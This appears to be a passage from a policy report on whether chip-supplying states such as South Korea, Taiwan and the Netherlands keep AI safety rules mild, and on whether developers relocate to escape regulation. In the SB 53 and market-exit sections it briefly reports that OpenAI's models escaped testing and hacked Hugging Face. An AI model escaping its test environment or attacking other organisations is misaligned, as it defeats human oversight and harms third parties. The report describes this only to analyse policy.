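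The last category matters most for frontier AI. Its threshold is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer with 100,000 processors, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would reach that in about 29 days and the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in less than three. The EU presumes that a model above its threshold carries systemic risk, though the developer can try to rebut this. South Korea's category covers only models that reach its threshold and also meet both of the other conditions. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore presumed to carry systemic risk in Europe but falls outside the Korean category. A developer whose training methods improve may be able to build a very capable model without reaching 10²⁶.

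It is less clear whether South Korea also requires developers to test their models. Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but they later count Article 30 of the Korean Act as such a duty. That article is mainly about state support for certification, and under it providers of high-impact AI should try to obtain certification. This falls well short of a duty to test, so the abstract seems more accurate.

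South Korea's fines are very small. IAPP gives the maximum as 30 million won, about $20,000, for failing to notify users, failing to appoint a local representative or disobeying an order from the minister. Going by that list, a developer that neglected its safety duty would risk a fine only if it also disobeyed an order. The orders are a more serious threat. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the minister can inspect a company and tell it to suspend or correct what it is doing.

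South Korea's rule on local representatives covers some of its memory customers. Foreign AI companies without an office in the country must appoint a representative there if they pass any one of several thresholds, such as a million daily users in South Korea or total revenue of 1 trillion won ($662 million). In September 2025 the science ministry announced that the rule would cover companies like OpenAI and Google, as Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported. Two weeks later OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK hynix for very large quantities of memory, and South Korea still kept the rule. A government very worried about upsetting its memory customers might have dropped it, but this is weak evidence because appointing a representative costs a company like OpenAI almost nothing.

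### The Korean grace period

South Korea has been much more cautious about enforcement. In its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, published for comment in November 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least a year without fines. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that in December the ministry rejected calls to suspend the Act's duties themselves. During the grace period, the ministry also generally does not investigate companies, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations.

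Critics disagree about whether the law does too much or too little. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank, calls the compute threshold blunt and objects that the law makes companies report on their procedures rather than show that their systems perform well. A second IAPP article, *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, argues that the government used the decree to delay the law's consequences and narrow its reach. It quotes official documents that describe the grace period as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

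The grace period is due to end in January 2027. On 8 December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, asked the government to extend it (Electronic Times, 2026). The federation says the ministry has not finished the detailed standards, so companies may build systems to meet provisional ones and then have to rebuild them. Of 101 start-ups in a survey presented in January, only 2 percent had a compliance plan and were preparing to carry it out. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports one lawyer's criticism that it is unclear which companies have which duties, and that victims lack a proper way to get redress when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident.

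South Korea's AI duties already apply, and a company that ignores them risks an order and a fine once the grace period ends. Most comparable countries have no such duties. The law therefore doesn't count against the prediction that chokepoint states regulate about as strictly as their peers, though an unenforced law would.

### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan counts as a chokepoint because its companies dominate the supply of some chipmaking materials, such as advanced photoresist. Its parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and the Act was fully in force by that September. It sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and asks companies to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate when someone uses AI to violate people's rights, and can then give advice or guidance, but it can't fine anyone under the Act. Ministers said they wanted to make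 Japan the easiest country in the world to develop and use AI.

Schwab and colleagues found 25 Japanese provisions on general-purpose AI, none of them in binding law. They warn that this doesn't mean Japanese companies can do as they please. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Since June 2026, for example, a guideline on government purchasing has required suppliers of generative AI to have their systems checked before release and again after a major update. A supplier that refuses breaks no law but could lose the government as a customer.

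### The EU AI Act in the Netherlands

EU regulations apply directly in every member state, so the Dutch parliament could not have weakened the AI Act by itself. Ireland allegedly helped companies by enforcing privacy law laxly, but the Netherlands could do little for frontier developers this way because the EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, so the Dutch have some room to be lenient there.

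Article 55 of the Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. They may do the testing themselves. They must also protect the models against cyberattacks and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A developer that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million, which is 15,000 times South Korea's maximum.

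In 2026 the EU postponed part of the AI Act by adopting the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Commission had proposed in November 2025.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine those developers | August 2026 | Unchanged |
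| Duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The Commission said the main reason for the delay was that standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies need to comply. The delay helps employers, banks and manufacturers much more than frontier developers, whose duties stayed in place. It is unclear whether the EU will fine an American developer. Anton Leicht, a policy analyst cited by Schwab and colleagues, considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile.

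### Comparison with places that hold no chokepoint

Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the EU. Five researchers searched for laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026, and kept 101 documents that either defined general-purpose AI or dealt with a risk specific to it. They recorded every provision in these documents on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They found 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences, which are cases where a full search for one of these subjects found nothing. Only 85 of the provisions (22 percent) are in binding law.

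The table compares the four chokepoint cases with four other rich democracies. It counts only rules on general-purpose AI, so it may omit broader AI laws.

| Jurisdiction | Chokepoint | Binding provisions | Binding safety duty on model developers | Duty to report serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands (EU law) | Lithography | 26 | Yes | Binding |
| South Korea | Memory | 8 of 16 | Yes, from 10²⁶ operations | Guidance for financial firms |
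| Taiwan | Fabrication | A few, in two sectoral laws | No | None |
| Japan | Chip materials | 0 of 25 | No | Guidance for public bodies and their suppliers |
| United Kingdom | No | 12 of 44 | No | Not binding |
| Australia | No | A few of 45, all sectoral | No | Not binding |
| Canada | No | A few | No | None |
| Switzerland | No | 0 | No | None |

Two of the four chokepoint jurisdictions, the Netherlands and South Korea, put binding safety duties on model developers, and none of the other four jurisdictions does. Fear of losing customers should produce the opposite pattern. But the sample is very small, and two jurisdictions picked at random from the eight would both be chokepoints about 21 percent of the time (6 of the 28 possible pairs). The Netherlands also got its rules from the EU, most of whose members hold no chokepoint. Without the Netherlands, the difference between the two groups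 depends entirely on South Korea.

Taiwan best fits the suspicion that chokepoint jurisdictions have incentives against regulating AI safety. It relies most on chips for its security, and its AI law is among the mildest. Yet Canada and Switzerland don't depend on chips for their security, and their rules are about as mild as Taiwan's or milder. Canada relies on a voluntary code that major frontier developers have not signed, and an expert there told the researchers that the government was avoiding a general AI law because it prioritises commercialisation. Switzerland has a single relevant document and seems to rely on the EU's rules reaching its suppliers. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but only those that companies choose to submit.

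Taiwan's binding provisions mostly forbid particular uses of AI and place no conditions on the models themselves, so there is no binding duty to evaluate models. Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about whether Taiwan's guidance covers evaluation, since they list such rules in their main table but say in their text that there are none.

The counts have other weaknesses. They show how much a government has written, though a single strong duty may matter more than ten weak ones. The team used an AI model to find many of the provisions, and a researcher checked each one. Nobody on the team read Korean well, so they relied on an outside expert and on machine translation, which they tested by translating the text back. The categories also draw heavily on the EU AI Act, which helps the EU score well.

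### The reasons officials and companies give

In the official explanations of these laws and the commentary on them, nobody says that AI rules must stay mild to keep chip customers. Yu and colleagues attribute the slow progress of Taiwan's law, first drafted in 2019, partly to a "wait-and-see" strategy of watching how other governments regulated. They defend its lack of detail by arguing that rigid rules for a fast-moving technology soon go out of date. South Korea's ministry speaks of "minimum regulation" and of giving companies time to adjust. It has said it may extend the grace period depending on international standards and market conditions, terms broad enough to cover almost any commercial concern.

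The Taiwan News commentary comes closest to describing the suspected motive for not regulating AI. It predicts that regulation will stay loose because Taiwan wants to embed itself more deeply in the world's AI supply chains, and it compares AI's growing value as a deterrent with that of semiconductors. But this is a commentator's interpretation, not an official's statement, and it concerns Taiwan's wish for a larger role in AI rather than a risk that Nvidia would order fewer chips if Taiwan regulated chatbots.

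Such explanations are weaker evidence than legislative hearings like those Romano used to study Delaware, and private lobbying may leave no public record. Still, chip companies usually say publicly what they want from their governments, and their best-known demands concern things other than AI rules. TSMC has worried about shortages of electricity, water, land and workers. Samsung and SK hynix wanted chip researchers exempted from South Korea's 52-hour limit on the working week. In 2024, when ASML hinted that it might expand outside the Netherlands, it complained about limits on skilled migration and crowded local infrastructure. The Dutch government responded with a €2.5 billion plan for the Eindhoven region, which suggests that a government can do a lot for a chip company without changing its AI rules.

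In July 2025, ASML's chief executive joined the heads of more than 40 other European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, in asking the EU to pause the AI Act for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules would make it harder for Europe to develop AI and for its industries to use it. The Commission refused at first, and the Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect in August. In November, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems.

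The letter is poor evidence that governments fear losing chip customers. The AI Act doesn't affect whether chipmakers buy ASML's machines, and the company has more direct interests in AI. It uses AI in its own products, and two months after the letter it invested €1.3 billion in Mistral and became its largest shareholder.

Amazon Web Services, a large customer of the chip industry, has praised the lenient first year of South Korea's AI Basic Act. The company called the country's emphasis on guidance over punishment a useful reference for other governments, according to 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*. It also warned that rules which differ from country to country discourage investment in AI. Because the company's argument concerned investment rather than memory purchases, it supports the idea that South Korea may be lenient as a host jurisdiction more than as a supplier.

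### Other explanations for mild rules

None of the eight places in the table has a frontier developer, though an EU rule might reach one elsewhere in Europe. Schwab and colleagues think this explains much about the rules these places have adopted, because governments can't easily regulate how a foreign company trains a model when they can neither license nor tax the company. They can more easily regulate the banks, online platforms and public bodies that use the model. This would explain why Taiwan, Japan, Canada and Switzerland have no duties on developers, even if chips played no part, but it doesn't explain why South Korea adopted them.

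South Korea's high threshold may have made that decision easier. According to Schwab and colleagues, even Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere have trained their models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If the same is true of Korean developers, the safety duty applies only to large foreign companies for now.

Hopes for a domestic AI industry are the best-documented motive. Taiwan's Ten AI Initiatives plan aims for NT$15 trillion ($475 billion) in output and 500,000 well-paid jobs by 2040. South Korea chose five domestic teams in 2025 to build national AI models with state support, one of them led by SK Telecom, a sister company of SK hynix. Since July 2026 an amendment to the Korean Act has required public bodies to give AI products priority when considering purchases, and the National Assembly is working on further laws to promote the industry, according to the Korean news outlet Edaily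 (2026). In November a presidential committee decided that the government should generally amend existing laws before writing new ones on AI (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

The wider sample somewhat supports this explanation. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted some of the most demanding bills, while countries with larger AI industries tend to prefer voluntary rules. But none of the four bills has passed, and Schwab and colleagues treat the pattern as a question for further research.

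American pressure is harder to assess. In August 2025 President Trump threatened to impose tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or regulations discriminated against American technology companies, and to restrict exports of American chips to them. The threat is awkward for Taiwan and South Korea, which help make the chips but can't sell them freely if the US government objects. In November 2025, as part of a trade deal, South Korea promised that its digital laws would not discriminate against American companies. The text mentioned network fees and online platform regulation, but not AI.

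The timing of these laws only partly supports the idea that US pressure shaped them. South Korea passed its AI law before Trump returned to office, so his threats can't explain the original text. They might have encouraged the grace period, although Korean companies were also asking for one. Taiwan passed its law two months before it signed its trade agreement with the United States, so it may have been careful not to upset the talks. But its drafts had relied on broad principles since before those talks began.

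The US put more direct pressure on Europe. Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the US mission to the EU had urged the Commission and several governments to reject the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. The EU published the code in July anyway. The US International Trade Administration describes South Korea as an attractive market and advises American companies to prepare for its AI law. This suggests that the US government can tolerate such rules, although advice to exporters is not a negotiating position.

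### Whether clear rules win customers' trust

Some supporters of Taiwan's law argue that regulation will help Taiwan keep its customers. Mok and Chu write that a country so important to the AI supply chain has to show foreign governments and companies a system they can trust, and that a predictable framework would make Taiwan a "secure, reliable harbor for innovation". Yu and colleagues add that companies that can document their tests and risk controls will have an advantage in procurement and cross-border supply chains. Taiwan's representative office in Singapore helped publish their report, so it is partly an advertisement, but also a sign of how Taiwanese officials want foreign partners to see the law.

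The argument works best for companies that sell AI products. A Taiwanese maker of medical software must meet European rules before selling in Europe, which would be easier if Taiwan's own tests were similar. This may be one reason Taiwan adopted a definition of AI close to the EU's. Tseng says in *Taiwan's strategic leap into AI* that the shared definition will make cross-border cooperation and market access easier.

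The argument is much weaker for chips. Nvidia needs TSMC to deliver on time, keep its designs secret and produce few defective chips. Taiwan's rules on labelling AI images or assessing government software don't affect any of these. If a strict AI law would not drive Nvidia away, clear rules are unlikely to attract more of its business.

Taiwan's AI law gives foreign buyers little assurance so far, because it has no mandatory tests or penalties. The voluntary evaluation centre is probably more useful to exporters than the law for now. If the rules that Taiwan must write by January 2028 include tests that foreign regulators recognise, its software companies would have a good commercial reason to support them, and TSMC would have no obvious reason to object.

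## Would AI developers move to places with weaker rules?

In theory, regulatory competition should be strongest among jurisdictions that host data centres, so South Korea and Taiwan might keep their AI rules mild to attract them, even if chip buyers don't care about those rules. Whether that makes sense depends on how readily developers would leave over stricter rules.

### Predictions of offshore AI

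Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, predicts that some places will help AI companies avoid regulation, as financial havens help people hide money. In his example, a firm wants to use a model without safeguards to produce election misinformation, which its home country forbids. A holding company in Bermuda licenses the model from an Irish firm, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law, rents a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey. He expects software to be even harder to control than ships, because shipowners escape costly rules through flags of convenience even though ships are huge and easy to track.

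That last step is doubtful for frontier AI. A model is software, but training one takes a building full of scarce chips that uses as much electricity as a town. Nussbaum accepts that the best systems belong to large firms with a lot to lose, and expects smaller firms to obtain capable models later. Open-weight models have since made his election example easier to carry out, because the firm no longer has to train or license a model. The prediction is therefore more convincing for the misuse of existing models than for the training of new ones.

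In the article *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move their work to countries with fewer rules. He gives no example of a developer that has done so. He wants governments to admit AI systems to their markets only if the developer keeps auditable records of how it trained and tested them.

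Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI—Or a Roadblock?*, an essay first published in July 2025, welcomes competition between governments, arguing that it improves their rules much as competition between restaurants improves service. It says that American registries' share of the world's shipping capacity has fallen from half in the 1950s to about half a percent now, and warns that AI development could move abroad too. It recommends Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and El Salvador as "flags of convenience" for AI start-ups.

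Most of the attractions it lists are low taxes, quick incorporation and government support. These matter a good deal to a start-up with ten employees, but much less to a developer that needs 100,000 chips and the power to run them. Estonia is also an odd place to go to avoid AI regulation, since the EU AI Act applies there.

### The argument that fear of flight is the danger

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that governments should fear their own reaction to competition more than the competition itself. Abiri mainly disputes the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win an AI race against a rival state. Part of the case for that belief is that talent and capital would otherwise leave. Abiri rejects the three assumptions the belief depends on: that a lead in AI lasts, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that getting ahead without safeguards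 makes a country more secure. If every country drops its rules because the others might, none gains a lasting lead and all of them face more dangerous AI.

Abiri cites a public leaderboard on which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 to 1.7 percent between January 2024 and February 2025. China had binding rules while it was catching up, contrary to the assumption that it doesn't regulate AI. It has required security assessments for public AI services since 2023, and one of them reportedly delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months.

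The evidence that regulation attracts investment is weaker, because much of it comes from other industries. For example, start-ups that joined a British scheme for testing financial products under a regulator's supervision raised 15 percent more funding. But a scheme that helps small firms get to market is very different from a duty to test frontier models. Abiri also accepts that badly designed rules do harm, citing what American banking reform cost small banks.

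Threats to leave are much easier to find than departures. Abiri cites a survey in which 43 percent of British founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad, but founders can say this without intending to move. Anthropic told the US government in 2025 that American developers might have to relocate overseas, but because of a shortage of electricity rather than regulation. Still, Delaware's experience suggests that a legislature may weaken its law before many companies have left, so threats can work even if companies wouldn't carry them out.

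### What a developer can move

A developer can train its models elsewhere, put its headquarters elsewhere or stop selling in a country, and each of these avoids a different kind of rule. People who predict that developers will leave often treat these as a single decision.

| Move | Rules it can avoid | Rules it leaves in place | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train models in another country | Rules on what happens in a data centre | Rules on the company and on sales | Power, chips, delay |
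| Move the headquarters | Rules on companies based there | Rules on sales | Staff, investors, legal work |
| Stop selling in a market | Rules on sales | Rules where the developer works and trains | All revenue from that market |

Copyright disputes show how developers can avoid a country's rules by training models elsewhere. Getty Images sued the British company Stability AI in London for training an image model on its photographs. In 2025 it dropped the claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. In a copyright consultation that year, OpenAI told the British government that companies choose where to train partly based on how clear and easy to follow the rules are.

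A safety rule can depend on where a model is sold rather than where it is trained. If Britain required tests before anyone could sell a model to British customers, the requirement would apply whether the developer had trained the model in Manchester or Abu Dhabi.

### What decides where a data centre goes

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in each of ten countries, including construction, chips, electricity, staff, taxes, delays and revenue over twelve years. In the model, a US centre is worth about $10 billion over its life. The table shows how much of that value various setbacks would destroy.

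| Setback to an American data centre | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | About $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Typical state tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60 percent of it | $172 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one like Finland's | $60 million |

Delay costs the most because the owner loses months of revenue from chips that customers want immediately. Land and wages matter less, since chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 percent of the initial investment and cost roughly the same everywhere.

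The study's model doesn't include AI safety law, but we can make a rough comparison. Suppose a safety rule costs a developer $20 million a year for twelve years. At the study's discount rate of 6 percent, that is worth about $168 million today, slightly less than the cost of a three-month delay. A developer pays to test an AI model only once, however many data centres it owns, so the cost matters even less for a larger project. A rule that kept a finished data centre idle for a year while officials reviewed an application would cost much more.

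Before the war with Iran, a large project took about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany, according to informed estimates based on a limited number of projects. If delays cost as much in South Korea as in the United States, the 16 extra months there would cost a developer more than $700 million. South Korea's electricity grid is a much bigger obstacle to attracting data centres than a strict AI law would be. One important transmission line is eight years behind schedule.

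In 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing power, China 14 percent and the European Union less than 5 percent. The EU had already fallen far behind when the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, so the Act probably doesn't explain the EU's small share.

Some developers do move to escape regulation. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that American developers avoid local opposition by choosing friendlier states, and that some developers in Germany are reportedly turning to Belgium because the German grid is congested. In Texas, OpenAI's Stargate project got its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying. So hosts do compete through their rules, mostly those on land, power and pollution.

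Distance to users matters little for training, because training doesn't serve customers. It doesn't yet matter much for most uses of finished models either, though some privacy laws require companies to process data locally. Security matters more, because a thief who copies a model's weights can use the model. Experts told Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, that developers would find it much harder to protect weights abroad.

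### Chips for the Gulf

The Gulf states are the best test of whether another country can draw frontier developers away from the United States. They offer energy, capital, and quick permits. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents attended the launch of a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such project outside the United States.

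But the UAE could not fill the campus without American permission to import the chips. The first licences covered only chips that American companies would operate, not chips for the Emirati company G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company had to meet "very strict conditions", according to Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*.

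That November, the United States let G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) says that many chips is enough for a data centre of about 100 megawatts, or 2 percent of the planned Abu Dhabi campus. The United States attached security and reporting requirements, and it gave its approval only after American officials had pressed the UAE to keep its promises to invest in the United States.

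In July 2026, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) relaxed US rules to let the Emirati government and approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence. Two Emirati AI companies are on the approved list, but to stay on it they must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. A business that moves to the Gulf for chips may therefore end up more firmly under American law than before.

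The American conditions, however, covered China and technology theft, not whether developers tested their models for dangerous abilities. Just Security objects that the July rule dropped even the security conditions on earlier shipments, including limits on remote access by Chinese customers. The remote access rule of November 2026 appears to restore some of those limits. A country that controls the chips can stop a host country from becoming a refuge only from the rules it cares about, so the United Arab Emirates has no need to require safety tests if the United States doesn't.

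The war has probably affected the Gulf's appeal more than any AI law. Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026 and damaged another in Bahrain. Before the war, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that a data centre in the UAE would be worth 3.5 percent more than one in the United States. With a six-month delay, more expensive materials and war insurance, it would be worth 1.7 percent less, and with a longer war, 7.8 percent less.

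In September, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the UAE was quietly changing its plans for the campus. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new design spreads the computing across smaller, fortified sites.

### Special compute zones

A special compute zone is an area where a government approves data centres faster than elsewhere. The main European proposal, *AI data centres in Europe* by the Brussels think tank CFG, would have the EU require zones in most member states but would not change the rules on AI. A single office would handle all the permits for a site and decide within 180 days, compared with more than two years in most member states now. If officials missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead.

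CFG would add security rules at the same time. Ordinary commercial work would need basic protections, such as encrypting model weights. Centres that train large models would face stricter checks, and centres doing defence work would need secure hardware and staff vetted by the intelligence services. Britain's AI Growth Zones also offer faster planning approval, faster grid connections and cheaper electricity.

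A host government that can shorten delays can ask for safety measures in return. On the Carnegie figures, getting a data centre running a year earlier would be worth about $550 million to its owner. If the safety measures cost a fraction of that, the owner would still be far better off than in a slower country with no safety rules. This works only while competing hosts are slower, and they could catch up if many of them create zones.

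### What strict data laws did to data centres

There is little direct evidence on how AI safety laws affect data centres, because the laws are so new. In *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026) studied older laws that restrict sending personal data abroad. They counted data-centre openings in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024 and used a language model to grade each country's law from 0 (no restriction) to 6 (official approval required for every transfer). A person who graded a random sample of 20 laws agreed with the model on all of them.

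A law counted as strict from level 4 upwards, the level of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and 71 countries had one by the end. The study uses an event-study design, which follows each country before and after the year its strict law arrived and compares it with countries that had no such law yet or never adopted one. The basic equation is

ΔY = α + η + βD + ε.

ΔY is the number of data centres a country gains in a year. α accounts for the country's lasting characteristics, and η for worldwide events that year. D is 1 once the country has a strict law and 0 before, and β is the effect of the law. ε is everything left over.

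| Countries | Extra data centres a year | Change from before the law | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 158 | 0.68 | +21% | No |
| Economies close to final demand | 1.33 | +33% | Yes |
| Economies far from final demand | 0.08 | +3% | No |
| Richer half (by total GDP) | 1.05 | +22% | Only weakly |

Most countries showed no response. Openings clearly increased, by about a third, in economies "close to final demand", where more businesses sell directly to consumers and therefore handle more personal data.

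Several checks suggest that the laws caused the increase. Openings were not already rising faster in the countries that later adopted strict laws. The laws had no effect on cryptocurrency mines, which need cheap power but no personal data, so a general drive to attract data centres is an unlikely explanation. The effect was also larger for stricter laws. Neighbouring countries neither gained nor lost data centres, so there is no sign that a strict law in Germany, say, pushed investment into Ireland or Finland.

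The main result is less certain than it appears in the table. Testing several groups of countries raises the odds that one will show an effect by chance. After correcting for this, the result for consumer-facing economies is no longer statistically significant in the raw data (p = 0.18), though it is highly significant with the most extreme values capped (p = 0.001). Governments may also have passed other digital policies at the same time.

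Kässi and Lehdonvirta explain the increase with a model in which the law requires companies to do a minimum share of their computing at home, where it costs more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit of computing costs 1 abroad and 1.20 at home, and a new law raises the required home share from 20 to 40 percent. The average price rises from 1.04 to 1.08. If output grows with the square root of computing, companies cut their total use by about 7 percent, but their use at home rises by about 85 percent, so the country gets more data centres.

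A data-transfer law draws data centres into a country because it makes consumers there harder to serve from abroad. A safety law would not have this effect. If it applied only to models trained inside the country, it would make local training more expensive and could push it out. If it applied to every model on sale there, it would do neither. Frontier training also differs from the ordinary cloud services that fill most data centres, and Kässi and Lehdonvirta note that their model leaves out the scarce chips that frontier training needs.

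The study does provide evidence against the broader fear that strict digital regulation drives data centres away. Companies accepted costly rules in places where they wanted to keep their customers, much as shipowners accept port inspections.

### Ireland as a regulator of its own guests

A company that cannot escape a law may still be able to choose who enforces it. The GDPR applies to any company that offers services to people in the EU, wherever it is based. But in cross-border cases, the regulator in the country where the company has its main European office takes the lead. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have that office in Ireland. About ten large companies, mostly foreign-owned, have recently paid around half of all Irish corporation tax.

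Ireland's Data Protection Commission was often more lenient than its European counterparts wanted. In December 2020 it proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. Other European regulators objected, and the European board that settles such disputes made the commission raise the fine, which came to €225 million in 2021. In a later case the commission wanted to stop Meta from sending Europeans' data to the United States but not to fine it. The board overruled the commission again, and in 2023 the commission fined Meta €1.2 billion.

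These cases fit Lancieri and colleagues' claim that technology companies captured the regulator, but they don't prove it. The commission had few staff for such large cases, and it argued that a fine for Meta would be disproportionate. Most of these companies came to Dublin for low taxes and an English-speaking workforce, not for lax privacy enforcement, and several arrived long before the GDPR took effect in 2018.

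The commission has since been stricter about AI. In June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts after the commission asked it to, and resumed the following year. In August 2024, the commission went to court to stop X from training its Grok model on Europeans' posts, and X agreed to stop using the disputed data. Neither company moved its European headquarters as a result.

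Ireland's record suggests that a country hosting companies that bring it valuable tax revenue is more likely to enforce a shared rule leniently than to repeal it. The remedy was to let countries that did not receive that revenue overrule Ireland. The EU AI Act goes further for general-purpose models by having a central office supervise them.

### California's SB 53

California is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a law there should be a good test of whether regulation makes developers move their headquarters. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them, be able to shut them down and undergo yearly outside audits. OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that leaving would not help, because the bill covered any company doing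 business in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest models regardless of their use.

Senator Scott Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. According to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the amended bill drew on advice from a group of experts Newsom had convened. Technology industry lobbying weakened the bill further, according to Winshell (2025) in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. Newsom signed it that September.

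SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). It does not require models to meet a safety standard before release.

There are no reports that a frontier developer has left California because of SB 53. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law after its own models escaped from testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). The next month, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on compulsory independent checks and emergency shutdowns.

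This is only a weak test, because SB 53 requires little that the leading developers were not already doing. A law closer to SB 1047 might have driven a developer away. The threat of departure may also have led legislators to soften the bill before it passed.

OpenAI runs a very large data centre in Abilene, Texas, where it could get power quickly. The company is still subject to California's SB 53, because the law applies to developers wherever their data centres are. Data centres already had good reason to leave California for Texas, and California could regulate their owners without losing many more.

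### Leaving a market

Developers sometimes withdraw from a market. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. ChatGPT returned about a month later, after OpenAI added privacy notices and age checks. That May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and it still sells there.

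Such threats rarely last because leaving a large market is expensive. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a fifth of it from Europe, would give up $2 billion a year by leaving, nearly seven times the largest fine it could receive for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. A small country has less leverage. If Taiwan provided half a percent of the developer's revenue, leaving would cost $50 million a year, and complying with a demanding Taiwanese rule might well cost more.

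Rules on sales also don't cover what a developer does before it sells anything. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing and that SB 53 did not cover the incident. Governments can regulate development before sale only through rules on the company or the data centre, which a developer can escape by moving. A host jurisdiction that wants to regulate training therefore has more reason to fear that developers will leave than one that regulates sales. But based on the Carnegie figures, it would have to impose very heavy costs or long delays before moving was worthwhile.

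## Could suppliers use their position to raise safety standards?

A country that tried to attract AI developers by having no safety rules would still have to import its chips, and the states that make them could refuse to supply them. Several researchers have proposed using the supply chain this way, so that chokepoints would help enforce safety rules instead of giving governments a reason to avoid them. No government has adopted these plans, and the two most detailed need American support.

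### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement based on the controls on nuclear material. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts its members from exporting such material to countries that don't comply with International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. The agreement would treat advanced AI chips in much the same way.

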